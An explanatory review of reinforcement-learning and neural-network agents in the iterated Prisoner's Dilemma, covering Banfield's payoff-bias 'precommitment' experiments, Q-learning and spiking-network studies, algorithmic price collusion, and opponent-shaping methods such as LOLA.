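| **Far-sighted network cooperates** | 2 | 1 + ψ |
| **Far-sighted network defects** | 1 − ψ | 0 |

A student determined to study feels less torn when staying at home and so works better, while going to the pub against that resolve makes the student doubly miserable. Banfield preferred this method because the extra input had given both kinds of mixed outcome the same reward.

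The results, in per cent of rounds, were:

| ψ | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55 | 6 | 34 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 0 | 52 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

The first row adds up to 174 per cent. The 79 is probably a misprint for 5, which would bring the total to 100. With that correction, mutual cooperation fell from 55 to 33 per cent before rising to 75. Banfield's claim that a larger ψ promotes cooperation depends on the last row.

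### What the payoff bias rewards

The altered payoffs have a simple structure. Let H be 1 if the far-sighted network cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let L be the same for the myopic network. The reward that both networks receive is

(1 + ψ)H + (1 − ψ)L.

Setting H and L to 0 or 1 reproduces all four payoffs in the matrix, so each network's move contributes to the payoff independently of the other's. As long as ψ is below 1, both networks do better by cooperating. The shared reward had already removed the dilemma, so the bias does not resolve one.

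ψ changes the relative importance of the two networks. At ψ = 0, each adds 1 by cooperating. At ψ = 0.9, the far-sighted network adds 1.9 and the myopic one only 0.1, so the far-sighted network should learn to cooperate quickly and the myopic one should have little incentive to. If the letters in outcomes such as CD follow the order in the payoff matrix, the far-sighted network cooperated in 99 per cent of rounds at ψ = 0.9 and the myopic one in 76 per cent. This also explains why nearly all the rounds without mutual cooperation were CD.

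The results at ψ = 0.5 do not fit the pattern. The far-sighted network cooperated in only 33 per cent of rounds, compared with 85 per cent for the myopic network, even though it had three times as much to gain from cooperating. Perhaps it settled on a bad rule early in one or more of the three games. Chance differences between games seem large enough to hide the effect of a substantial change in the payoffs.

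ψ works oddly for a model of self-control. The myopic network is the one that gives in to temptation, so a useful restraint should make defection less attractive to it. Raising ψ instead makes defection more attractive and removes most of the network's reason to cooperate. At ψ = 1, the myopic network's reward is 2 if the far-sighted network cooperates and 0 if it defects, whatever the myopic network does.

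Banfield noticed that as ψ rises, the four payoffs merge into two groups, one near 2 and the other near 0, and described one as tending towards cooperation and the other towards defection. But the far-sighted network's move alone determines which group a round falls into. A large ψ therefore makes the lower brain's choice irrelevant, which brings the model close to the Control Model that Banfield had wanted to replace, although neither network has to overrule the other.

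### Whether changing the payoffs is precommitment

Changing the payoffs can reasonably count as precommitment, because many real commitments leave the tempting option available but make it less attractive, as Antabuse does for alcoholics. Banfield gives another example from Schelling, in which addicts write a letter confessing their addiction, to be sent to someone if there is evidence that they have taken drugs again. The letter doesn't prevent them from taking drugs, but it lowers the value of doing so.

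The bias also meets Banfield's requirement that precommitment be irrevocable, in the sense that the networks cannot change it during a trial. Finally, Banfield argues that if precommitment leads people to choose the larger-later reward, and the bias leads the networks to cooperate, then one could interpret the bias as precommitment. This agrees with the view in the thesis that whether a dieter refuses a cake matters more than why.

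The argument from effects is the weakest of these. Many things can increase cooperation, including a larger reward for cooperating, a better learning rule or a lucky set of starting weights. If they all counted as precommitment, no experiment could test whether precommitment increases cooperation, because it would do so by definition.

The addicts' letter also differs from ψ in that the addicts write it themselves, at a time when they prefer to stay clean, and they could refuse. Neither network chooses ψ or gives up anything for it. Banfield sets it before play begins, and the networks then learn whatever the new payoffs reward. This changes the networks' incentives, but they have not committed themselves to anything, just as pigeons have not when an experimenter gives them more grain for waiting.

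*Self-control with spiking and non-spiking neural networks playing games* (2010), a later article from the project, applies the same kind of payoff bias to both non-spiking networks and spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of real neurons. It describes the bias more cautiously, as "a technique resembling the precommitment effect".

A closer equivalent of the addicts' letter would keep the original Prisoner's Dilemma and the individual rewards. Defecting in that game always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, so a fine of more than 1 point for each defection would make cooperating the better move. The experimenter could let a network accept or refuse this fine before the game. Accepting would be precommitment if the network would otherwise have defected. Banfield's networks could not make this choice because they can only output whether to cooperate or defect in the current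 round.

### Evolving the bias

Banfield's larger question was why people need precommitment at all. The thesis considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. Precommitment may result from a conflict between the higher and lower brain. It may be a side effect of traits, such as anger, that evolved because they help people make commitments to others. Or it may result from a compromise between innate responses and learning, since evolution cannot equip the brain with a fixed response to every situation.

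To explore these explanations, Banfield let the bias evolve with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. The first version worked like this:

1. Each of 20 individuals carries a string of four bits, which the program reads as a number from 0 to 15. It divides the number by ten and treats anything above 1 as 1. The result is that individual's ψ.
2. For each individual, the program creates two networks with random weights. They play the game with a shared reward for 250 rounds, using that individual's ψ. The average total over three games is the individual's fitness.
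3. The fittest individuals survive into the next generation. The program fills the remaining places by combining the strings of randomly chosen pairs, and occasionally flips a bit.

The networks' weights are not inherited, so each new pair has to learn the game from the beginning. Only ψ evolves.

In the first run of 20 generations, the population didn't settle on any value of ψ. Some fitter values also left fewer copies than less fit ones, though the theory of genetic algorithms predicts the opposite. Banfield raised the mutation rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and later increased the share of survivors from 25 to 40 per cent. By the end of the next run, only two values of ψ remained. In a run of 100 generations, individuals with ψ of 0.5 or more were fitter than average and left more offspring. Cooperation also became more common as ψ rose.

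Banfield concluded that a bias towards future rewards has an evolutionary benefit. But fitness was the total of the payoffs that ψ had itself altered. If h and l are the shares of rounds in which the far-sighted and myopic networks cooperate, then average fitness per round is

(1 + ψ)h + (1 − ψ)l = h + l + ψ(h − l).

The term h + l is what the networks would have earned without the bias. The term ψ(h − l) is a bonus they get when the far-sighted network cooperates more than the myopic one. Suppose the far-sighted network always cooperates and the myopic one always defects. Over 250 rounds their fitness is 250 if ψ = 0 and 500 if ψ = 1, although their behaviour is the same in both cases. A fitness of 500 is the highest possible, and equals that of two networks that always cooperate.

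A fair test of ψ would let it influence learning but count fitness in the unaltered payoffs, just as an animal that evolved to enjoy its food more would not have more offspring unless it also ate better. Banfield's earlier results give a rough idea of the outcome. At ψ = 0.9, the networks earned 1.96 points a round in altered payoffs and would have earned 1.75 in unaltered ones. Without the bias, the best of the three trials produced 1.54. Some benefit might therefore remain, but this is far from certain because the unaltered payoff at ψ = 0.5 was only 1.18.

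The coding of ψ also favoured high values. Six of the 16 possible strings give ψ = 1, while each lower value has only one string. On average, about 63 per cent of a random initial population will therefore have ψ above 0.5. In a population of only 20, a value that is common at the start can easily take over by chance.

Banfield's measure of cooperation also makes these runs harder to interpret. The earlier experiments measured mutual cooperation, but here Banfield counted CC and CD together, which gives the far-sighted network's cooperation rate. This is the rate that ψ directly rewards. Banfield compares its rise with Baker and Rachlin's finding that people cooperated more when a computer was more likely to reciprocate. The two curves look alike, but a higher ψ and a more reliable partner both increase the payoff for cooperating, so any learner that responds to payoffs could produce such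 a curve, with or without precommitment.

### Why less patience paid

In a second set of runs, Banfield also let the learning settings evolve. Each individual carried values for the far-sighted network's step size and discount factor, the myopic network's learning rate, and ψ. The runs lasted 100 generations. The text of the thesis gives a population of 200, but the outline of the program gives 20.

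The fittest individuals usually had ψ above 0.5 and learning rates above zero. No individual with ψ = 0 reached the maximum fitness of 500, which Banfield took as evidence that learning alone was not enough. But with ψ = 0, both networks have to cooperate in every round to reach 500, whereas with ψ = 1 only the far-sighted one does. There were also fewer individuals with ψ = 0 that could have reached it. A random population of 200 would be expected to include only 12 or 13 of them, compared with about 75 with ψ = 1.

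Fitter individuals also tended to have a low discount factor, below about 0.3. Banfield called this surprising, because a higher discount factor makes the network more far-sighted, and far-sightedness was expected to lead to cooperation. The same tendency appeared among individuals with ψ = 0.

The payoffs make this result much less surprising. With the shared reward, cooperating earns a higher reward in the current round, so a network gains nothing from giving future rewards more weight. A high discount factor may also make it harder to learn from failure. Suppose both networks defect and receive 0, and the far-sighted network's table gives a value of 0.5 to both the current situation and the next. With γ = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, a clear signal to change. With γ = 0.9, it is 0 + 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the network barely corrects its estimate.

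There was therefore no selection pressure for patience in this game. A high discount factor could be useful in the original Prisoner's Dilemma with individual rewards, if the other network learns to reciprocate.

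## Networks that learn independently

Two networks that each receive their own payoffs face a real Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike Banfield's networks when they shared a reward. Each is an independent learner, meaning that it learns from its own rewards and treats the other network as part of its environment. A fixed program such as Tit-for-Tat always follows the same rule, but another learner changes its behavior as it learns, so the consequences of a move keep changing. For example, one network may learn that defecting earns a higher payoff, and its partner may learn the same a few rounds later.

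### Tables and recurrent networks

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this problem with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no model of the other player and can learn during play. A Q-learner estimates the value Q(s, a) of making move a in situation s. After each round, it updates its estimate for the move it has just made:

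new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · best Q in the next situation)

Here r and γ are the payoff and discount factor, as before, and the learning rate α sets how far a single round can shift the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the payoff is 4, the best estimate in the next situation is 5 and γ is 0.1. The new estimate is 4.25 with α = 0.9 and 2.25 with α = 0.1.

A learner that remembers one round can keep its estimates in a small table, with two moves for each of the four situations CC, CD, DC and DD. A recurrent neural network instead feeds some of its activity back into itself, so it can carry information over from earlier rounds. Sandholm and Crites tried both, and the tables did better. Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010) found the same in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They suggest that the game has too few situations for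 a network's ability to generalise to help much.

Even so, learning to cooperate was slow. Vassiliades and Christodoulou write that Sandholm and Crites reported mutual cooperation in half of the final rounds, after 62.5 million rounds of play.

### Partners that do not learn

Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, first had table-based learners play fixed programs for 1,000 rounds. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3, so the threshold for sustaining cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), is 1/7, or about 0.14. They used Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative that estimates the value of the next situation from the move the learner actually makes there instead of the best one.

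With γ = 0.9, both learners behaved as a far-sighted, selfish agent should, exploiting a partner that always cooperates but cooperating with Tit-for-Tat. At the better of two learning rates, the Q-learner exploited the constant cooperator in 80 per cent of rounds and reached mutual cooperation with Tit-for-Tat in 93 per cent. The figures for SARSA were 85 and 95 per cent.

With γ = 0.1, which is below the threshold, mutual cooperation with Tit-for-Tat fell to between 18 and 25 per cent. The partner stayed the same, so this drop is good evidence that the patient learners cooperated because they gave weight to later payoffs.

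One result looks strange at first. Against a partner that always defects, the Q-learner still cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds, although cooperating earned −3 and defecting −2. The reason lies in how it explored. The learner cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + exp((Q(D) − Q(C))/t)),

where t, known as the temperature, fell from 11 to about 1 during the game. If defecting is worth 1 point more than cooperating, this formula gives a 27 per cent chance of cooperation even at t = 1. With a different exploration rule, which made a random choice one time in ten, the learners defected almost 95 per cent of the time. Nearly a third of the Q-learner's moves were therefore cooperative only because its designers had made it experiment.

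### Why impatient learners cooperated with each other

When Vassiliades and colleagues paired two learners, the effect of the discount factor reversed. The table gives the percentage of rounds with mutual cooperation when both players used a learning rate of 0.9:

| | Both γ = 0.9 | Both γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learners | 41 | 69 |
| Two SARSA learners | 48 | 66 |

Banfield's evolved networks had also done better with a low discount factor, but they shared a reward, whereas the Q-learners here still faced the dilemma. At γ = 0.1, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, yet two Q-learners playing each other both cooperated in more than two thirds of rounds. A Q-learner with the same discount factor rarely cooperated with Tit-for-Tat.

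A simplified calculation, which ignores later rounds and sets t = 1, suggests why. If two Q-learners have mostly been defecting, and each values defection at −2 and cooperation at −3, each still cooperates 27 per cent of the time. In about one round in 14, both cooperate by chance and each earns 4. With a learning rate of 0.9, the value of cooperation then jumps from −3 to 3.3. The value of defection stays at −2, because a Q-learner updates only the move it made. Each player now has about a 0.5 per cent chance of defecting in the next round.

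Mutual cooperation tends to last once it has begun, while mutual defection soon ends. The learners cooperate because their estimate for defection is out of date, not because they expect retaliation. The estimate reflects rounds in which both defected, and they rarely try defecting again to find out that it would now yield a payoff of 5.

This account also explains the effect of the learning rate. At α = 0.1, the same lucky round would raise the value of cooperation only from −3 to −2.3, still below the value of defection, so the players would probably go back to defecting. In the experiments, mutual defection was more common at low learning rates.

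A high discount factor (γ) makes each update depend heavily on the estimated value of the next situation, and that estimate is unreliable while the other player is still changing. Vassiliades and colleagues found that, with γ = 0.1, both Q-learners learned positive values for cooperating and negative values for defecting in every situation. With γ = 0.9, some values that were positive for one player were negative for the other.

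The learner cannot make the same mistake against Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat always cooperates after a cooperative move, so defecting after mutual cooperation gives the learner a payoff of 5 every time.

The researchers chose the exploration schedule so that one type of learner would settle on mutual cooperation within 1,000 rounds, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why fast, short-sighted learners did well. None of the pairs in the table above had settled by the end.

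### Changing the rewards inside the agent

The learner for which they chose the schedule does not learn from the payoffs of the game. It first converts them into internal rewards:

| | T | R | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 | 0.14 |
| Internal rewards | 3.81 | 1.76 | −44.82 | −46.32 | 0.04 |

The internal rewards still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection now brings a very low reward, while the gain from exploiting a cooperator remains small. A learner with γ = 0.1 is now above the threshold rather than below it. Against Tit-for-Tat, such learners reached mutual cooperation in at least 70 per cent of rounds, compared with at most 25 per cent for learners using the ordinary payoffs.

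Two learners with these internal rewards and a learning rate of 0.9 cooperated with each other in 97 per cent of rounds when γ was 0.1 and in 94 per cent when it was 0.9. They also learned faster than ordinary Q-learners. After 200 rounds with γ = 0.1, they had earned 88 per cent of the highest possible joint payoff, compared with 23 per cent for the ordinary Q-learners.

The lower threshold cannot explain all of this, because a learner with γ = 0.9 was already far above it. The size of the rewards probably also matters. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing in game theory, but the exploration formula compares the difference between two values with a fixed temperature, so larger differences make a player explore less. At the start of a game, when t is 11, a player that values cooperation at 4 and defection at −2 still defects 37 per cent of the time. With internal values of 1.76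 and −44.82, it defects about 1 per cent of the time. One round of mutual cooperation could then be enough to fix the players' behaviour.

The way Vassiliades and Christodoulou found such rewards supports this explanation. Their evolutionary program started with ten sets of payoffs, changed them at random while keeping the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and retained the best sets over 50 generations. All learners had γ = 0.9. With the most commonly studied payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the probability of mutual cooperation reached only 0.12 in 1,000 rounds. When the program could use values between −1 and 1, the best set produced mutual cooperation in about 52 per cent of rounds. With values between −32 and 32, this rose to about 96 per cent.

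The program scored each set of payoffs by how often two learners cooperated. High cooperation was therefore the goal of the search, and finding it shows that the search worked. Vassiliades and colleagues compare the result to evolution, which gives animals inborn rewards that help them reproduce. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because natural selection favours an animal for its own success, and an animal that exploited its partner might do better than one that cooperated. As with Banfield's ψ, the learner does not choose the change, so this is not precommitment.

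### Spiking networks

The same group continued the Birkbeck project's work on self-control, using networks of spiking neurons. Christodoulou, Banfield and Cleanthous designed the basic network for *Self-control with spiking and non-spiking neural networks playing games*, and Vassiliades and colleagues used it to compare two learning rules. The two players share 60 input neurons. Each has its own 60 hidden neurons and two output neurons, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

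The hidden and output neurons are of a type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming pulses, or spikes, raise a neuron's voltage, which leaks away again unless more arrive. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A round works as follows:

1. For 500 milliseconds, the input neurons signal what both players did in the previous round.
2. During that time, each network receives its payoff from the previous round, scaled down, as a reward or punishment whenever the output neuron responsible for its last move fires. The connections change accordingly.
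3. At the end, each network makes the move whose output neuron is firing faster.

In the first learning rule, which Sebastian Seung proposed, a connection passes on each spike only with some probability p. If the connection has just transmitted a spike, a reward raises p and a punishment lowers it. The second rule, from Răzvan Florian, changes the strength of the connection instead. A reward strengthens connections whose input spike came shortly before the receiving neuron fired and weakens those whose input spike came shortly after. A punishment has the opposite effect.

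Both rules need a record, called the eligibility trace, of what a connection did just before the reward arrived. Under Seung's rule, each transmission adds 1 − p to the trace and each failure to transmit subtracts p, so unusual events change the trace more. The trace then fades at a rate set by its time constant. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, 37 per cent of it is left after 20 milliseconds.

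Longer traces led to much more mutual cooperation in games of 200 rounds:

| | Short trace (2 ms) | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Seung's rule | 60% | 91% (20 ms) |
| Florian's rule | 50% | 88% (25 ms) |

Under Florian's rule, the figure was 49 per cent when one network had a long trace and the other a short one. Under Seung's rule, networks with short traces did learn to cooperate, but only after about 100 rounds.

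Vassiliades and colleagues call the long trace a strong memory and conclude that memory is important for cooperation. But the trace records spikes, not moves, and it fades too quickly to connect a defection in one round with retaliation in the next. A round lasts 500 milliseconds, and less than 2 per cent of even the longest trace remains after 100 milliseconds. The trace helps link the current reward to the spikes that earned it. The results therefore do not support the researchers' further claim that the networks learned to resist temptation for the sake of long-term reward.

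The training scheme itself offers another route to cooperation. While a network is learning from a round, its input describes that same round, and its next move follows immediately. The payoffs T and R are positive and P and S are negative, so training pushes each network towards these responses:

| Last round (own move first) | Payoff | Move that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 4 | Cooperate |
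| DC | 5 | Defect |
| CD | −3 | Defect |
| DD | −2 | Cooperate |

This well-known strategy is called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. Two players who follow it return to mutual cooperation within two rounds of any other outcome, whether or not they care about the future. The networks may not have followed it exactly. A strict win-stay, lose-shift player would cooperate every other round against an opponent that always defects, but Vassiliades and colleagues report that the spiking networks played fixed opponents much as the tables did.

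The networks also needed an extra training signal. When only one output neuron received rewards, they reached mutual cooperation in 31 per cent of rounds under Seung's rule and 28 per cent under Florian's, little more than the 25 per cent expected by chance. The connections had reached their maximum strength, and under Seung's rule both output neurons fired at about the same rate. The researchers therefore gave the other output neuron a signal of the opposite sign, so that punishing one move encouraged the alternative. Banfield's selective bootstrap rule similarly treats the opposite of a failed move as correct. The signal raised mutual cooperation to the 91 and 88 per cent in the table, without changing the game or the weight the networks gave to later rounds.

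Even the way neurons reset can affect cooperation. Christodoulou and Cleanthous (2010), in *Does High Firing Irregularity Enhance Learning?*, used the same design with Florian's rule. In one version, a neuron's voltage returned to its resting level after each spike. In the other, it fell only to 91 per cent of the threshold, which makes neurons fire less regularly, as cortical neurons do. Mutual cooperation rose from 39 per cent with the full reset to 61 per cent with the partial one.

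The irregular networks also did better at a standard logic problem that involves no partner or temptation. They probably cooperated more because they had become better learners. The 39 per cent is far below the 88 per cent that Vassiliades and colleagues obtained with the same design and trace length but different learning and firing rates.

### Learning algorithms and people

Economists have compared Q-learners with people by giving both the same games. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) set T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and δ, which was the chance of another round for people and the discount factor for the algorithms. For each game, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with a memory of one round, stopping when neither learner in a pair had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. Each pair then played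 another 1,000 rounds without learning or exploring. The data on people came from earlier experiments and from new ones with 240 participants.

The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, with the algorithms first and people second:

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for δ | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| δ = 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
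| δ = 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| δ = 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

Both groups cooperated more when R or δ was higher, apart from a small drop in the last column. People cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 games, though four of the differences were not statistically significant.

People and the algorithms differed most at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms almost never did. Trust may be part of the explanation. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, an earlier version of the work, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) calculated how likely a cooperative partner must be for opening with cooperation to be worthwhile. At δ = 0.75, the required chance is 81 per cent when R = 32 but only 27 per cent when R = 40. People's cooperation tripled between these two games, while the algorithms' did not change.

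People have long experience of cooperating and can guess at a partner's intentions, whereas a Q-learner starts with no experience and has to discover cooperation by chance at the same time as its partner. Its low cooperation rate in this game does not mean that it was too impatient, since 0.75 is well above the threshold of 0.40.

These results seem to contradict those of Vassiliades and colleagues, whose Q-learners cooperated even below the threshold. However, the economists used a learning rate of 0.15 instead of 0.9, let exploration die away completely and trained the algorithms for far longer. A single lucky round of cooperation has much less effect on such a learner. At a learning rate of 0.05, about 70 per cent of the algorithms always defected even in the four games with the highest R and δ, compared with around 20 per cent at higher learning rates.

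More exploration had mixed effects on cooperation. In the main experiments, an algorithm tried each move in each situation purely at random 20 times on average. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation at δ = 0.95 and R = 40 rose from 55 to 85 per cent, slightly above the human rate. At δ = 0.9 with the same R, it fell from 39 to about 20 per cent, so a small change in the game can reverse the effect of a change in the algorithm. Giving the algorithms a memory of two or three rounds made less difference than changing R or δ.

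### Different ways of cooperating

People and algorithms differed more in their strategies than in their cooperation rates. In the four games with the highest R and δ, between 83 and 95 per cent of people used Tit-for-Tat, permanent defection after the other player's first defection, or a variant of one of these. The algorithms hardly ever learned to defect permanently in response to a defection. Some used Tit-for-Tat, but more used win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round.

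Two players who use win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They cooperate 50 per cent of the time, and at R = 48 they average 36.5 points a round, compared with 48 if they always cooperated. Either player could earn more by switching alone to constant defection, which would yield 50 and 25 points in alternate rounds instead of 48 and 25. The strategy is therefore never an equilibrium against itself. Yet at R = 48 it was the algorithms' most common strategy, with a share of 56 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 64 per cent at δ = 0.95. This is why the algorithms' cooperation rate fell when future rounds became more important.

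Learners can arrive at this strategy by accident. Suppose both defect in every situation, and the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection drifts below that of cooperating. If both switch to cooperation at about the same time, each receives R, which reinforces the switch. They still defect after mutual cooperation because their estimates for that situation have not changed. The strategy became less common when the researchers maintained a minimum level of exploration, but did not disappear.

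In the main experiments, each algorithm trained with a single partner, whereas people met a new partner in every game. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained algorithms in groups of ten, with new pairs for each game. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or more. Most of the remaining cooperation came from algorithms that defected permanently after a defection, a strategy that fixed pairs almost never learned. Training took longer in groups, which may account for some of the change, but much of the cooperation in fixed pairs seems to have depended on two particular learners adapting to each other.

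### When cooperation is collusion

Sellers who set prices are in a similar position to players of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping the price high corresponds to cooperating, and undercutting the other seller corresponds to defecting. Economists call sustained cooperation of this kind collusion, and it makes buyers pay higher prices.

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published simulations in which Q-learners that set prices for competing sellers often learned to charge collusive prices. Klein reported similar results in 2021. Kasberger and colleagues write that average prices in these studies fell after one algorithm undercut the other, then gradually rose again. This pattern is better evidence of a punishment strategy than a high price alone, because it shows how the algorithms respond to a defection. Hettich later found comparable outcomes when neural networks replaced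 the tables that Q-learners use to store their estimates.

Other studies suggest that high prices can arise without punishment. Dolgopolov, Banchio and Mantegazza, and others have found that Q-learning can produce cooperation even when the learners have no memory. Such learners cannot respond to a partner's last move, so they cannot threaten to punish defection, and mutual defection is their only equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the cooperation to a coupling between the two learners' estimates, which leads both learners to switch to cooperative moves at the same time.

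Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) showed that the updating rule strongly affects the prices algorithms learn to charge. When their algorithms updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, prices stayed above the competitive level. When the algorithms also updated their estimates for the prices they had not charged, prices quickly fell to the single-round equilibrium. This fits the explanation above that Vassiliades and colleagues' short-sighted learners cooperated because their estimates of what defecting would earn were out of date.

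It is harder to say how far the simulations apply to real markets. Real sellers can do much more than choose between two moves. Training also takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, so an algorithm that changed its price once an hour would need more than 20 years. A seller would probably have to train it in a simulation first, and an algorithm that had learned to collude with one simulated rival might not collude with a different one. But pricing algorithms often face the same competitor for a long time, and Q-learners cooperated most in fixed pairs. Economists have begun to study pricing algorithms in use, for example at German petrol stations and among sellers of allergy medicines.

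Buyers pay the higher price whether the algorithms punish undercutting or have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, but the remedy may differ. If the cause is poor learning, a better updating rule might bring prices down, but an algorithm that has learned to punish price cuts could keep them high however accurate its estimates are.

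## Agents trained to influence other learners

In opponent shaping, designers train an agent to account for how its moves change what the other agent learns. Independent learners ignore this effect. Researchers say "opponent" even when both agents could gain by cooperating.

### Why gradient learners defect

Many neural agents learn by policy gradients, repeatedly adjusting their parameters a little in whichever direction raises their expected return. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) calls an agent a naive learner if it does this as though its partner's policy were fixed. The paper's agents remember only the previous round, so a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD).

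With Banfield's payoffs, a cooperative move costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x after its partner cooperates and y after its partner defects. For the partner, cooperating costs 1 point now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(x − y), so it is worthwhile only if

2γ(x − y) > 1.

With γ = 0.96, the value that Foerster and colleagues used, x − y must be more than about 0.52. An agent with random starting weights usually responds less strongly than that, so its partner learns to defect. The agent learns to defect for the same reason. As x and y both fall towards zero, so does x − y, and neither agent has a reason to start cooperating again.

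### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues changed what the agent tries to maximise. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, which depend on both agents' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. A naive agent 1 increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Under their method, known as LOLA, it increases the return it would get after its partner's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

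and η is the size of the partner's step. If the step is small, this is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂. The partner's step depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour affects what the partner earns. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant as Foerster and colleagues do, gives the direction in which agent 1 changes its policy:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The naive learner uses only the first term. The added term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much agent 1 can alter the partner's incentive to make that change.

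To see what one update does, suppose that both agents start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened in the last round. Agent 1 can raise or lower x and y:

1. Its partner does not respond to its moves yet, so cooperating more only costs agent 1 points. Each of x and y applies in about half of the rounds, so the naive term is about −0.48 for both.
2. The partner's incentive to cooperate is −1 + 2γ(x − y). A higher x increases this incentive and a higher y reduces it, in both cases by 1.92 per unit.
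3. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to agent 1. If η is 0.25, the added term is 0.25 × 2 × 1.92 = 0.96 for x and −0.96 for y.

| | Naive term | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after the partner cooperates (x) | −0.48 | +0.96 | +0.48 |
| Cooperating after the partner defects (y) | −0.48 | −0.96 | −1.44 |

Agent 1 therefore becomes more likely to return cooperation and less likely to forgive defection, which moves it towards Tit-for-Tat. Once x − y passes 0.52, the partner gains by cooperating even if it is a naive learner. If the partner learned more slowly, with η below 0.125, the added term would be too small and x would fall along with y.

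Foerster and colleagues' payoffs are Banfield's with 2 subtracted from each, so the scores given here have 2 added to make them comparable. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, two naive learners averaged 0.02 points a round and two LOLA agents averaged 0.94. Constant mutual cooperation would earn 1. The probability of playing Tit-for-Tat was 20.8 per cent for the naive learners and 81.0 per cent for the LOLA agents. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA agents' average score fell to 0.83 and their probability of playing Tit-for-Tat fell to 66.4 per cent.

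They also paired the two learning rules. The table gives the points per round earned by an agent using the rule on the left:

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

LOLA earns more against either partner, so a designer who cares only about the agent's own return would choose it. If two designers both chose it for this reason, their agents would cooperate, even though the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. A more elaborate version that assumes its partner uses LOLA earned only 0.83 against a LOLA agent.

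LOLA requires knowledge of the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the partner's policy from its moves, which worked less well. A later method, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), made the result less dependent on how the designer parameterises the policy. According to *LOQA* (2024), another successor blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

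### Rounds and episodes

In these experiments, the game repeats at two levels. An episode consists of many rounds, during which the agents' policies stay fixed and a player can only reply to the other's moves. Between episodes, the partner's policy changes as it learns. Tit-for-Tat works within an episode, by punishing defection in the next round. A shaping agent also uses what its partner will have learned by the next episode.

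An agent can value later rounds of a game without valuing the rewards that arrive after its partner's later updates. Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through Probing*, gave their agents a separate discount factor for those post-update rewards. Setting it to zero turned the agent into an ordinary Q-learner, which still discounted later rounds at γ = 0.99.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to shape a partner's learning without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The naive partner updates its policy after each episode. The shaping agent remembers several episodes in a row and updates only after the whole series, using the total reward, so it can learn that a move in one episode affects how the partner plays in the next.

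One difficulty is that a naive learner usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, a defection in one game contributes only about a hundredth of the partner's update, but that update then affects all 100 games. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, counts this later effect across the whole batch. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current episode, and when they used it to train the same kind of network, the whole group ended up defecting.

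### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Exploiting a naive learner is often the best way to shape it. Suppose agent 1 cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. With Banfield's payoffs, the partner earns 0.2 points a round by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting. If the partner always cooperates, agent 1 earns 1.4 points a round, more than it would from mutual cooperation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that the iterated game contains extortion strategies of this kind.

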